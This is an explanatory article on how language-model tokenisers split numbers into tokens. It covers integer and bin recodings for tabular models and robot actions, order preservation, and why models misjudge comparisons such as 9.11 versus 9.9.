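# How language models encode numbers as tokens: order, magnitude and meaningful constants

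## How a number becomes tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Before the model processes the text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: `t`, `ik`, `token`, ` is`, ` great` and `!`. The tokeniser also receives numbers, such as a body temperature, a price or an age, as strings of characters and cuts them up in the same way.

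A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens available to it, which its developers fix before training. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the usual size between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries. Among recent open models, *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 128,000 entries for DeepSeek-3.2, 151,643 for Qwen 3 and 262,144 for Gemma 3. No vocabulary can hold an entry for every number, so a long numeral (the written form of a number, as distinct from its value) must take several tokens.

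### Indices and embeddings

Each vocabulary entry has an index, a whole number that identifies it. These indices are easy to confuse with numbers in the text, which the tokeniser also converts into indices. *GPT-2 Tokenizer with unmerged digits*, by the developer cyrilzhang, gives an example. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, converts "123.45" into the indices 10163, 13 and 2231, which stand for `123`, the decimal point and `45`. The index 10163 identifies `123` but does not indicate its size, just as the gap of three between the indices of the decimal point (13) and the single digit `1` (16) has no numerical meaning.

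The index mostly reflects how the vocabulary was built. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party version of OpenAI's tokeniser software, reads the vocabulary from a file that pairs each token with a rank, and the tokeniser joins the characters of tokens with lower ranks earlier. `45` comes before `123` in GPT-2 because its characters were joined sooner when OpenAI built the vocabulary.

The model uses the index to look up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of learned numbers that represents the token in all later computation. The table has one row per vocabulary entry, so its size is the vocabulary size times the embedding length, as Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* illustrates. The index is only a label, so shuffling all the indices and moving the matching rows with them would leave every prediction the same.

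An embedding could in principle encode a number's value, but nothing in the standard design makes it do so. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) points out that models learn embeddings independently of the values that the tokens denote. The embedding for `154` does not start out close to the one for `153`, and any relation that develops between them comes from how both tokens occur in the training text.

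### Byte pair encoding and its irregular numerals

Many tokenisers build their vocabulary with byte pair encoding. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that translation systems could handle words missing from their training data. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every pair of adjacent symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and then counts again. Each merge adds one entry, so the final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, which the designer chooses.

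This works rather well for words. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" produce the symbols `low` and `er`, so the new word "lower" becomes those two pieces.

The procedure treats digits like any other characters. For example, a tiny training text might contain 2019 five times, 2020 four times and 1945 twice. Four merges would go as follows.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | 2019 | 2020 | 1945 |
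| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | | | `2` `0` `1` `9` | `2` `0` `2` `0` | `1` `9` `4` `5` |
| 1 | `2` and `0` | 13 | `20` `1` `9` | `20` `20` | `1` `9` `4` `5` |
| 2 | `1` and `9` | 7 | `20` `19` | `20` `20` | `19` `4` `5` |
| 3 | `20` and `19` | 5 | `2019` | `20` `20` | `19` `4` `5` |
| 4 | `20` and `20` | 4 | `2019` | `2020` | `19` `4` `5` |

To split a new numeral, the tokeniser starts from its single digits and applies merges in the order it learned them. The years 2019 and 2020 are one token each, but 2018 becomes `20` `1` `8` and 2021 becomes `20` `2` `1`. The numeral 2190 becomes `2` `19` `0` only because 1 and 9 often appeared together in the training text.

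At full scale, GPT-2 also splits similar numbers in different ways. The blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) repeats the standard example from an earlier piece by the same author. GPT-2 splits 2249 into `2` and `249`, 2250 into `22` and `50`, and 2251 into `225` and `1`. Its splits of round numbers also vary. According to *bpe blues +*, 2500 is one token, 3500 is `35` `00` and 4500 is `4` `500`, and the first number split into three tokens is 4761, as `4` `76` `1`.

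Whether a numeral gets a single token depends mostly on how often it appears in the training text. Buckley (2024) notes that 10000 and each year from 1930 to 2020 have their own tokens. Some numbers are split even below 1,000. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) works with 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999 in GPT-2, compared with all 1,000 in Llama 3.

### Two regular schemes

The repair keeps byte pair encoding but changes a step before it. *TokEval* (2026) explains that a tokeniser usually splits raw text into coarse segments by a fixed rule before merging starts, and no learned token can cross a split. In *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the rule for GPT-2 and GPT-3 contains `\p{N}+`, which matches a run of digits of any length, so merging could produce whatever chunks were common in the training text. The rule for cl100k_base, the encoding of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, contains `\p{N}{1,3}`, which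 matches one to three digits. The rule for Alibaba's Qwen models contains `\p{N}`, which matches a single digit.

Most later models follow one of these last two rules. Meta's Llama 2 splits every numeral into single digits, like Qwen, and Llama 3 groups up to three digits, like cl100k_base. Here are the GPT-2 examples and three other numerals under both rules.

| Numeral | One token per digit (Qwen, Llama 2) | Up to three digits (cl100k_base, Llama 3) |
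| --- | --- | --- |
| 486 | `4` `8` `6` | `486` |
| 2249 | `2` `2` `4` `9` | `224` `9` |
| 2250 | `2` `2` `5` `0` | `225` `0` |
| 2251 | `2` `2` `5` `1` | `225` `1` |
| 1234567 | `1` `2` `3` `4` `5` `6` `7` | `123` `456` `7` |
| -0.1234 | `-` `0` `.` `1` `2` `3` `4` | `-` `0` `.` `123` `4` |

*MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same counts as the last row, 5 tokens in cl100k_base and 7 in Qwen. The minus sign and the decimal point take one token each under either scheme, and no group of digits spans the point. A short decimal can therefore take more tokens than a much larger whole number. For example, -0.1234 takes five tokens in cl100k_base, while 1234567 takes three.

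By Buckley's count, a single-digit scheme needs 10 number tokens and a three-digit scheme needs 1,110. The larger figure includes 10 one-digit, 100 two-digit and 1,000 three-digit strings, because `7`, `07` and `007` are separate tokens with separate embeddings. But the three-digit scheme encodes long numerals in about a third as many tokens.

Neither scheme records place value in the token. The token `123` contributes 1,230,000 to 1234567 and 0.123 to the magnitude of -0.1234, and the model has to infer its place value from the surrounding tokens. The direction of grouping also matters for arithmetic. The table groups digits from the left, but a tokeniser can also group them from the right, as `1` `234` `567`.

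Even if a tokeniser's rules allow three-digit tokens, it can only use those in its vocabulary. *TokEval* trained tokenisers with UnigramLM, an alternative to byte pair encoding, under rules that allowed several digits per token. The resulting vocabularies contained the ten single digits but no entry with two or more consecutive digits.

Published token counts for the same numeral can also differ because some tokenisers put a space token in front of a number that stands alone. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts one token for 9 in Qwen and Gemma but two in Mistral and Phi, though all four split numerals into single digits.

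### What recent models use

Both schemes are still in use. OpenAI still groups up to three digits together. The documentation of *tiktoken rs*, another third-party version of OpenAI's software, lists o200k_base as the encoding for GPT-5. That encoding has the same one-to-three-digit rule as cl100k_base, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same merges and splitting rule as o200k_base. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) likewise lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss and the o-series as sharing one tokeniser.

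Qwen 3 keeps one token per digit. DeepSeek's method changed between versions. Hugging Face describes a single-digit tokeniser for DeepSeek-V2, while the rule for DeepSeek-V3 in *tiktoken 3.5.1* splits numbers into groups of one to three digits. Microsoft's Phi models also differ. The Phi model in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* uses one token per digit, but *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) finds that Phi-4 encodes every number up to 999 as a single token. Number tokenisation can therefore vary within a model family, so it should be checked for each version.

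Anthropic does not publish the tokeniser of its Claude models, so the evidence is indirect. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) used an Anthropic service that returns the number of tokens in a text but not their boundaries. The test added digits one at a time after the words "I ate", up to forty digits. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth, as it would if the tokeniser grouped digits in threes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the same counts for digits in September 2026.

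We cannot tell from these counts whether Claude groups digits from the left or the right, since a seven-digit numeral makes three groups either way. Buckley concluded in 2024 that Claude 3 grouped from the right, based on replies cut short by a token limit. That finding may not apply to the newest models. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Anthropic updated its tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7, and that the same input can now produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

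### Recoding and splitting

A value may be recoded, meaning replaced with another number or a label, before the tokeniser receives the text. For example, a hospital database might round temperatures to whole degrees, so that readings of 36.96 and 37.04 both appear as 37. After that, no tokeniser or model can tell the two readings apart.

Splitting a numeral into tokens loses no information, since joining `123`, `456` and `7` gives back exactly 1234567. It does affect how much the model must do to work out the value, because it determines how many pieces the numeral arrives in and which digits share a piece. When a model fails to distinguish two measurements, the difference may already have been lost in recoding, when the values were written as text, and the fix is to write more digits. If the difference is still present in the text, the place to look is the tokeniser, the embeddings or the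 model's later computation.

A tokenizer can split the same quantity differently depending on how it is written. A height of 1.75 metres is the same as 175 centimetres, but cl100k_base splits 1.75 into three tokens (`1` `.` `75`) and keeps 175 as one. Writing 1000 as 1,000 changes the tokens from `100` `0` to `1` `,` `000`.

Dong and colleagues wanted a language model to make predictions from tables of data, so they rescaled each numerical column to whole numbers from 0 to 999 and wrote the results as plain text before tokenising them. They chose this recoding with the tokeniser in mind, and each of those integers is a single token in cl100k_base. However, the model they trained is built on Qwen 2.5, which splits 486 into `4` `8` `6`, so it did not have the benefit of one token per value.

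Their estimated token counts separate the two steps. For decimals with four places, half of them negative, they expect an average of 4.5 tokens in cl100k_base and 6.5 in Qwen. After the change to integers, they expect 1 and 3. The gap between 1 and 3 comes only from splitting, since both tokenisers receive the same text. The drop from 4.5 to 1 is harder to attribute, because the integers are different, less detailed values and also split differently. An experiment that replaces decimals with integers therefore changes both the values and how they split. To separate the effects of these changes on a model's performance, it needs another condition, such as the same integers with the digits forced into separate tokens.

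## Rewriting measurements as integers and bins

Dong and colleagues trained a model, MachineLearningLM, to classify the rows of a table from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list 500 patients with their measurements and diagnoses, then 50 more whose diagnoses the model has to predict. The model's weights stay fixed during prediction, so it can learn about the new table only from the prompt. The more tokens each number takes, the fewer examples fit in the prompt, which is the main reason for recoding the numbers as short integers.

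### From measurement to integer

The recoding treats each numerical column separately and has three steps.

1. Compute the value's z-score: subtract the column's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Compute i = clip(round(120z + 500), 0, 999).
3. Write i in the prompt as ordinary text.

Here "round" takes the nearest whole number, with halves going up, and "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 999 into 999.

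A z-score of -0.1234 means the measurement is slightly below its column's average. Multiplying the z-score by 120 gives -14.808, adding 500 gives 485.192, and rounding gives 485. Every other z-score between about -0.1292 and -0.1208 also becomes 485.

The 500 in the formula puts the column's average near the middle of the range. The 120 sets the step size, so consecutive integers are 1/120 (about 0.0083) of a standard deviation apart. The range therefore extends about 4.17 standard deviations to each side of the average, which covers 99.997% of a normal distribution. Many real columns have longer tails, so clipping affects more of their values.

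Suppose a column of body temperatures has a mean of 37.0 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. A temperature of 37.8 has a z-score of 1.6 and becomes 692. Converting 692 back to 37.8 requires knowing that column's mean and standard deviation.

### What the integers save

The integers need no minus sign or decimal point. Dong and colleagues estimate that, counting the comma after each number, a z-score with four decimal places takes an average of 5.5 tokens in cl100k_base, while the integer that replaces it takes 2. In Qwen's tokeniser, the average falls from 7.5 to 4.

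MachineLearningLM gets the smaller saving because it is built on Qwen, which needs three tokens for most of the integers. Even so, for a table with 20 numerical columns, 32,000 tokens hold about 400 rows of integers in Qwen, compared with 213 rows of decimals, ignoring labels and instructions. In cl100k_base, the same number of tokens would hold about 800 rows of integers, compared with 290 rows of decimals.

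Some of this saving comes from dropping digits, though. Four decimal places distinguish z-scores that are 0.0001 apart, while the integers only distinguish steps of 0.0083. A z-score with two decimal places, such as -0.12, is closer to the integers in precision. Counted in the same way, it takes 4.5 tokens in cl100k_base and 5.5 in Qwen, which is 2.25 times as many as the integers use in cl100k_base and about 1.4 times as many in Qwen.

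Using integers was one of several changes that shortened the prompts. Dong and colleagues also replaced sentences such as "the first feature is 0.1234" with rows of comma-separated values, which they estimate shortens the prompts by another factor of 1.71 in Qwen. They also put 50 test rows in each prompt, so that 50 predictions use the same set of examples. With 1,024 examples, this reduces the tokens per prediction by a factor of 47.7.

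Dong and colleagues also chose integers because language models sometimes compare decimals incorrectly. A model may rank 1.11 above 1.9 because 11 is larger than 9. The mapping turns z-scores of 1.11 and 1.9 into 633 and 728. Both have three digits, so comparing them digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, and this works in Qwen too. This comparison fails between a two-digit and a three-digit code, such as 99 and 100, but only z-scores below about -3.34 get codes under 100. Dong and colleagues did not measure how often their base model made this mistake with z-scores, so we don't know how much avoiding it helps.

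### What the accuracy results show

Dong and colleagues made MachineLearningLM by further training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model with about 7 billion parameters, on about 3 million synthetic classification tasks. For each task, a program generated a table from a random network of cause-and-effect equations. Each table had 5 to 50 columns, 2 to 10 classes and up to 1,024 labelled examples.

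For the first million or so tasks, they used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, as a teacher and kept only the test rows it classified correctly. They dropped this filter for the remaining 2 million tasks but still skipped tasks on which the forest did no better than chance.

The main comparison uses 32 real datasets from the TALENT benchmark, and the appendices add 86 more. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the main 32. TabICL, a model built specifically for tables, also learns from examples without changing its weights. GPT-5 mini is a small general model that OpenAI released in 2025.

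| Labelled examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5 mini | MachineLearningLM | Random forest | TabICL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| 32 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| 128 | 58.6 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| 512 | 60.1 | 62.5 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 80.9 |

With 512 examples, MachineLearningLM beats its base model, Qwen, by 15.2 points. Dong and colleagues say they compared the two models "under identical prompting". If Qwen received the same integers and still reached only 60.1%, the integers alone can't explain the gap. The continued training is the obvious explanation.

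The integers could still have made that training more effective. Testing this would require training a second copy of Qwen on the same tasks, with decimals in place of integers, and comparing the two. The paper doesn't include this test in its main text or its appendices, which only list symbols and accuracies for individual datasets. The second run would also take a lot of compute, since the original training took about 300 hours on 40 GPUs.

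The results show that the integers keep enough information for many classification tasks, since the model came within 2.4 points of the random forest at 512 examples. It did much worse than TabICL on some currency-forecasting tables, which may need more precision. The prompts left out the column names, so we can't tell from these tests whether the mapping hides the meaning of a value such as an age of 18.

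Integers can improve accuracy indirectly by letting more rows fit in a prompt, nearly twice as many in Qwen. Doubling the number of examples raised MachineLearningLM's accuracy by 4.7 points between 8 and 16 examples, by 2.0 points between 64 and 128, and by 1.0 point between 256 and 512. So when a prompt is already full with a few hundred rows, the extra rows would probably add about one point. This rough estimate assumes that the model would learn equally well from decimals, which nobody has tested here.

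### Four ways to choose bins

The integer mapping is a kind of binning. Each integer stands for an interval of z-scores 1/120 wide, except 0 and 999, whose intervals are open-ended. Other recodings use fewer bins or put the edges in different places.

Suppose we divide data with minimum m and maximum M into k bins, numbered from 0 to k - 1. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and b is the code for a value x.

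- **Equal-width bins** divide the range into intervals of the same length: b = ⌊k(x - m) / (M - m)⌋.
- **Logarithmic bins** do the same after taking logarithms: b = ⌊k(log x - log m) / (log M - log m)⌋. Each edge is then a fixed multiple of the one before it.
- **Quantile bins** hold about the same number of data points each: b = ⌊k × F(x)⌋, where F(x) is the share of the data points that are smaller than x.
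- **Expert-chosen bins** use a list of edges that somebody picked for a purpose, and b is the number of edges less than or equal to x.

If a formula gives a number outside 0 to k - 1, the value goes into the nearest bin. For example, the first two formulas give k for the largest value, so that value goes into bin k - 1.

Here are eight invented blood test results for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, in milligrams per litre. Each binning method uses four bins. The equal-width edges are at about 32, 64 and 96, the logarithmic edges are at 2, 8 and 32, and an imagined doctor chose edges at 1, 3 and 10. The last column gives the integers from the mapping in MachineLearningLM, using the test results' mean of 19.3 and standard deviation of 41.2.

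| Result | Equal-width | Logarithmic | Quantile | Expert-chosen | Integer mapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 445 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 446 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 446 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 451 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 455 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 461 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 479 |
| 128 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 816 |

The one very high result makes the equal-width bins so wide that the other seven patients share a code. It also stretches the integer mapping, but that mapping has 1,000 codes, so the other patients still spread over codes 445 to 479.

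Logarithmic bins handle this column better because each bin covers the same ratio, here a fourfold increase. They can't encode zero or negative values unless someone shifts the data first, so they wouldn't work directly on z-scores.

Quantile bins use all four codes equally often. However, they separate 0.6 from 0.8 and put 12 and 128 together, even though the second pair is much further apart. The bin edges also depend on which patients are in the dataset. Adding ten more patients with severe infections could move a result of 12 to a lower bin.

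The doctor's bin edges don't change with the data, so a code means the same thing in every table. But choosing them requires someone who knows the subject, and edges that suit one question may not suit another. For example, a doctor tracking recovery from a severe infection would need more edges above 10.

### Robot actions as integers

In a second case, from robotics, the model outputs the integers. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, trained vision-language models to control a robot arm. RT-2 receives a camera image and a text instruction and writes the next movement as a string of eight integers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, one sets how far the gripper opens, and one can end the task.

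Each of these, except the command to end the task, is divided into 256 equal-width bins. If a coordinate could range from -10 to 10 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.08 centimetres wide, and a movement of 3 centimetres would become the integer 166. The robot converts the integer back into a movement, so any two movements in the same bin are carried out identically.

Brohan and colleagues assigned tokens to bins differently in their two base models. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so they used those tokens. PaLM-E did not, so they gave new meanings to its 256 least-used tokens. In the PaLM-E version, the token for bin 166 may previously have stood for a rare piece of text, with no connection to the token for bin 165.

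Other robot models adopted similar methods. OpenVLA replaces the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's tokeniser, according to *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The survey describes the bins as usually quantile-based, which can be misleading. In *MolmoAct* (2025), for instance, the bins are equal in width, and the quantiles only set the range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data. This stops a few extreme movements from stretching all the bins, as the result of 128 did in the blood test example.

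*MolmoAct* also changes how bins get their tokens by assigning them the last 256 tokens in the Qwen2 vocabulary in order, so that neighbouring bins get tokens with similar characters. This is meant to make their embeddings start out more closely related than those of arbitrary tokens.

### Why fast movements need a different code

These methods encode every coordinate of every command separately, which produces a lot of tokens when a robot needs many commands per second. A two-armed robot with 14 coordinates and 50 commands per second needs 700 tokens for one second of movement.

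In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) identify another problem with training on such data. An arm barely moves in a fiftieth of a second, so each token is usually close to the previous one for the same coordinate. A model can therefore predict most tokens well by copying earlier ones, and it gets little training signal about the movement as a whole.

They demonstrated this with a small model that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They sampled the same curves at 25 to 800 moments and assigned the height at each moment to one of 256 bins. The model did well at low sampling rates, but its error rose steeply as the rate increased, until the model just repeated the first value. The curves were no harder, so the cause must lie in how the binned tokens represented them.

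FAST encodes a stretch of movement, usually one second, in four steps.

1. Rescale each coordinate so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become -1 and 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each coordinate, which describes its path over time as a sum of cosine waves. The slow waves give the overall shape, and the fast ones describe sudden changes.
3. Multiply the size of each wave by 10 and round to a whole number. Most of the fast waves become 0.
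4. List these integers with the slowest waves of all coordinates first, and compress the list with byte pair encoding into a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens.

For a path x with H moments, numbered from 0, the size of wave j is s × Σ xₙ cos(πj(2n + 1) / 2H). In the usual form of the transform, s is √(1/H) for wave 0 and √(2/H) for the others.

With 256 equal-width bins from -1 to 1, a coordinate that moves steadily through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets the codes 140, 153, 166 and 179. The transform instead gives wave coefficients of about 0.5, -0.223, 0 and -0.016, which become 5, -2, 0 and 0 after multiplying by 10 and rounding. The two nonzero numbers describe most of the path, and byte pair encoding can merge the zeros. Reversing the steps recovers the path only approximately, as about 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38.

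The saving grows with the number of commands per second. Pertsch and colleagues report these average token counts for one second of movement.

| Robot data | Coordinates | Commands per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

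They compared the two methods at similar reconstruction accuracy, so the saving is easier to interpret than MachineLearningLM's, where the integers are also less precise than the decimals they replace.

Pertsch and colleagues also trained the same robot model with different encodings, a comparison that is missing for MachineLearningLM. With bins, the model made no progress on clearing a table or folding shirts, but with FAST it learned to do both. Replacing the bins in OpenVLA with FAST+, a version of the tokeniser trained on about a million movements from many robots, also improved its shirt folding considerably.

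Without the byte pair encoding, the robots did worse than with full FAST but still better than with bins, so the cosine transform and rounding must account for part of the improvement.

Even with its shorter code, a robot model using FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, while a version of the same model that produces movements directly, without tokens, takes about 100. The FAST version is slower because it generates its tokens one after another and uses a larger network to do so.

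FAST's improvement depends on values that change smoothly over time. The rows of a medical table don't form such a sequence, so a cosine transform would not help there. But the experiments show that an encoding can make a task much harder to learn even when it preserves the values accurately enough.

More recent robot tokenisers learn more of the encoding from data. *FASTer* (2025) trains a neural network to compress movements into a shared set of codes. *ActionPiece* (2026) also trains its tokeniser to preserve physical order, and measures how well neighbouring movements stay close together after decoding. FAST is not designed to preserve this order, since each of its final tokens can stand for a combination of several waves, and a higher token index does not mean a larger movement.

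The integer mapping in MachineLearningLM keeps its codes in order, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it "coarsens magnitudes" and can obscure constants with a meaning of their own, such as age 18. We need to check order, magnitude and constants separately, because an encoding can preserve one and lose another. In the blood test example, the equal-width bins never gave a higher result a lower code, but they put 0.5 and 12 in the same bin.

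## What it means for an encoding to preserve order

Dong and colleagues write that their integer mapping "preserves numeric order". This is true in the weaker of two senses. If f(x) is the code for a value x, the two senses are:

- **Strict order preservation**: if x < y, then f(x) < f(y). Different values always get different codes, in the same order.
- **Weak order preservation**: if x < y, then f(x) ≤ f(y). A larger value never gets a smaller code, but the two may tie.

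The first part of the mapping, 120z + 500, preserves order strictly. Rounding and clipping then create ties. In the body temperature example, rounding gives 37.800 and 37.801 the same code, 692. Clipping gives every temperature above about 39.1 the code 999, so patients at 39.5 and 41 degrees get the same code.

No recoding into the integers from 0 to 999 can be strict for every column, since a column with 1,001 different values has to reuse a code. If a column has fewer values, we could sort them and number them from 0, which is strict for those values. But a new value between two neighbours would have no code of its own.

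Under weak order preservation, we can still tell which of two values is larger if their codes differ. If f(x) < f(y), then x < y, because x ≥ y would imply f(x) ≥ f(y). If the codes are equal, we can't tell from them whether the values are equal or which is larger.

### What order is enough for

Order alone is enough to sort a column, find its largest value or pick out the median of an odd number of values. A decision tree also uses almost only order, since it classifies a row by comparing its values with a series of thresholds, such as checking whether a test result is at most 5.

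If a column has n different values in the training data, a threshold can split the rows in n - 1 ways. A strictly order-preserving recoding f keeps all of these splits, because x ≤ t exactly when f(x) ≤ f(t). The eight blood test results in the previous section allow seven splits, and numbering them from 1 to 8 in increasing order allows the same seven.

A recoding with ties allows fewer splits, because the number of splits is one less than the number of different codes. The integer mapping gave both 0.6 and 0.8 the code 446, so it used seven codes and allows six splits. The equal-width bins used only two codes, so they allow one split, between the result of 128 and all the others.

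Even a strict recoding can change what a tree predicts for new data. Many tree-building programs put the threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. The midpoint of 12 and 128 is 70, but the midpoint of their logarithms corresponds to about 39. A new value of 50 would therefore fall below the threshold in a tree trained on the original values and above it in a tree trained on their logarithms.

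Sums, averages, distances and ratios depend on more than order. Suppose one pair of patients has results of 4 and 6, and another has 0.5 and 12. The second pair has the higher average, 6.25 against 5. If we replace the results with their ranks from 1 to 8, the first pair becomes 5 and 6 and the second becomes 1 and 7, so the first pair has the higher average, 5.5 against 4. Ranking also changes distances, since 12 is one rank away from both 6 and 128.

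### Order between columns

The integer mapping uses each column's own mean and standard deviation, so it only keeps order within a column. Blood pressure shows the problem, because a reading consists of two numbers in the same unit: systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure, between beats. Suppose systolic pressure has a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 15, and diastolic pressure has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10. Before rounding and clipping, the codes for a systolic pressure s and a diastolic pressure d are:

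- systolic: 120(s - 125)/15 + 500 = 8(s - 125) + 500
- diastolic: 120(d - 75)/10 + 500 = 12(d - 75) + 500

A reading of 120/90 becomes 460 and 680, so the smaller pressure gets the larger code. This happens whenever the systolic pressure s is less than 1.5d + 12.5, where d is the diastolic pressure. With a diastolic pressure of 90, it happens for every systolic pressure below 147.5.

The codes show that this patient's systolic pressure is slightly below average and the diastolic pressure is well above average. A doctor may also want the difference between the two pressures, which is 30 here, but the codes differ by -220. Recovering the 30 would require the mean and standard deviation of both columns.

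This doesn't harm a standard decision tree, because each split tests only one column. But it can no longer be relied on for rules that compare columns, such as checking whether a dose exceeds the patient's limit or whether a sale price is below the cost.

One remedy is to use the same scaling for all columns that have the same unit. If we pool equal numbers of the two pressures, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 28.1, and 120/90 becomes 586 and 457. The order is right again, though each unit of pressure now covers about 4 codes instead of 8 or 12. Another remedy is to compute the difference before recoding and add it as a column.

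### Order that a model can use

An encoding can preserve order and still be hard for a model to use, because the model can't infer the order of tokens from their indices. For example, the version of RT-2 that reused rare tokens for its bins had to learn the order of the bins entirely from robot data.

Ordinary integers appear often in training data, and models have learned most of their order, but what they have learned also depends on how the integers are written in digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, which encodes every integer from 0 to 999 as a single token, on pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model chose the wrong number in 6% of pairs when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed.

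The last group was the hardest, even though its numbers are at least 100 apart. It should have been the easiest if the model relied on an overall sense of size. So giving each number its own token, as Dong and colleagues wanted to do, doesn't ensure that a model will compare the numbers by size.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found a similar mixture in models' judgments of how similar two integers are. The judgments reflected both numerical distance and edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another. By edit distance, 199 is closer to 999 than to 200.

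A model may also encode the order of numbers internally but fail to use it in its answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state picked the larger number 95% of the time.

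### Comparing numerals digit by digit

Comparing digits from the left orders integers of equal length correctly because the first difference is always larger than anything the later digits can offset. In 486 and 479, the tens digits differ by 10 in value, and the units digits can offset at most 9 of that.

The method fails for 86 and 486 because it compares the tens digit 8 with the hundreds digit 4. Writing 86 as 086 fixes this by lining up the hundreds digits, but Dong and colleagues don't pad their integers with zeros. Mapping z-scores to the range from 100 to 999 would also make every code three digits long, but it would leave a tenth of the codes unused.

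*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found signs that models depend on this kind of alignment. GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen models were better at picking the larger of two integers when the integers had the same length and began with the same digits than when the lengths often differed. Integers of different lengths are easier for a person to compare, because the longer one is always larger.

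Padding may not help a model that is already trained, though. Yang and colleagues found that zero padding improved addition in small models trained from scratch, but that changing the number format during fine-tuning did not help.

With decimals, the padding goes on the right instead of the left because the digits line up at the decimal point, so 9.9 becomes 9.90. Comparing digits from the left works even without this padding. The first digit after the point is 1 in 9.11 and 9 in 9.9, so 9.9 is larger.

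### Why models get 9.11 wrong

When a language model ranks 9.11 above 9.9, the usual explanation is that the tokeniser causes it to compare 11 with 9 as whole numbers. The cl100k_base tokeniser splits the two numerals into `9` `.` `11` and `9` `.` `9`. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) classes the error as a tokenisation artefact.

Some models write out this reasoning. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares 9.11 with 9.8, writes that 11 is greater than 8, and concludes that 9.11 is larger. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but here it matches the usual explanation.

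Qwen splits 9.11 into `9` `.` `1` `1`, so the model has no token `11` to compare with `8`, and comparing the tokens from left to right would have given the right answer. The mistake is therefore not evidence that the tokeniser is at fault. The model must have combined the two digits into eleven itself, perhaps because that is the right way to read many numerals in its training text. Dong and colleagues built MachineLearningLM on this model, so their integer mapping avoids a mistake that the base model can make.

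*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives stronger evidence against the simple account. Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, using three prompt formats. The model was wrong every time when the prompt labeled the question and answer "Q:" and "A:", and wrong at least 95% of the time in its standard chat format. It was right every time in a plainer format that ended with "Answer:". The numerals were the same in all three formats, so their tokens alone can't explain the difference.

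Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but his settings make a model give nearly the same output each time, so the repeats add little information. His tests of other pairs are more informative. The table compares the model's answers in the "Q:" and "A:" format with those we would expect if it read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number.

| Pair | Larger decimal | Expected from whole-number reading | Model's answer |
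| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | 8.7 |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | 7.9 |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | 3.4 |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | 10.11 |

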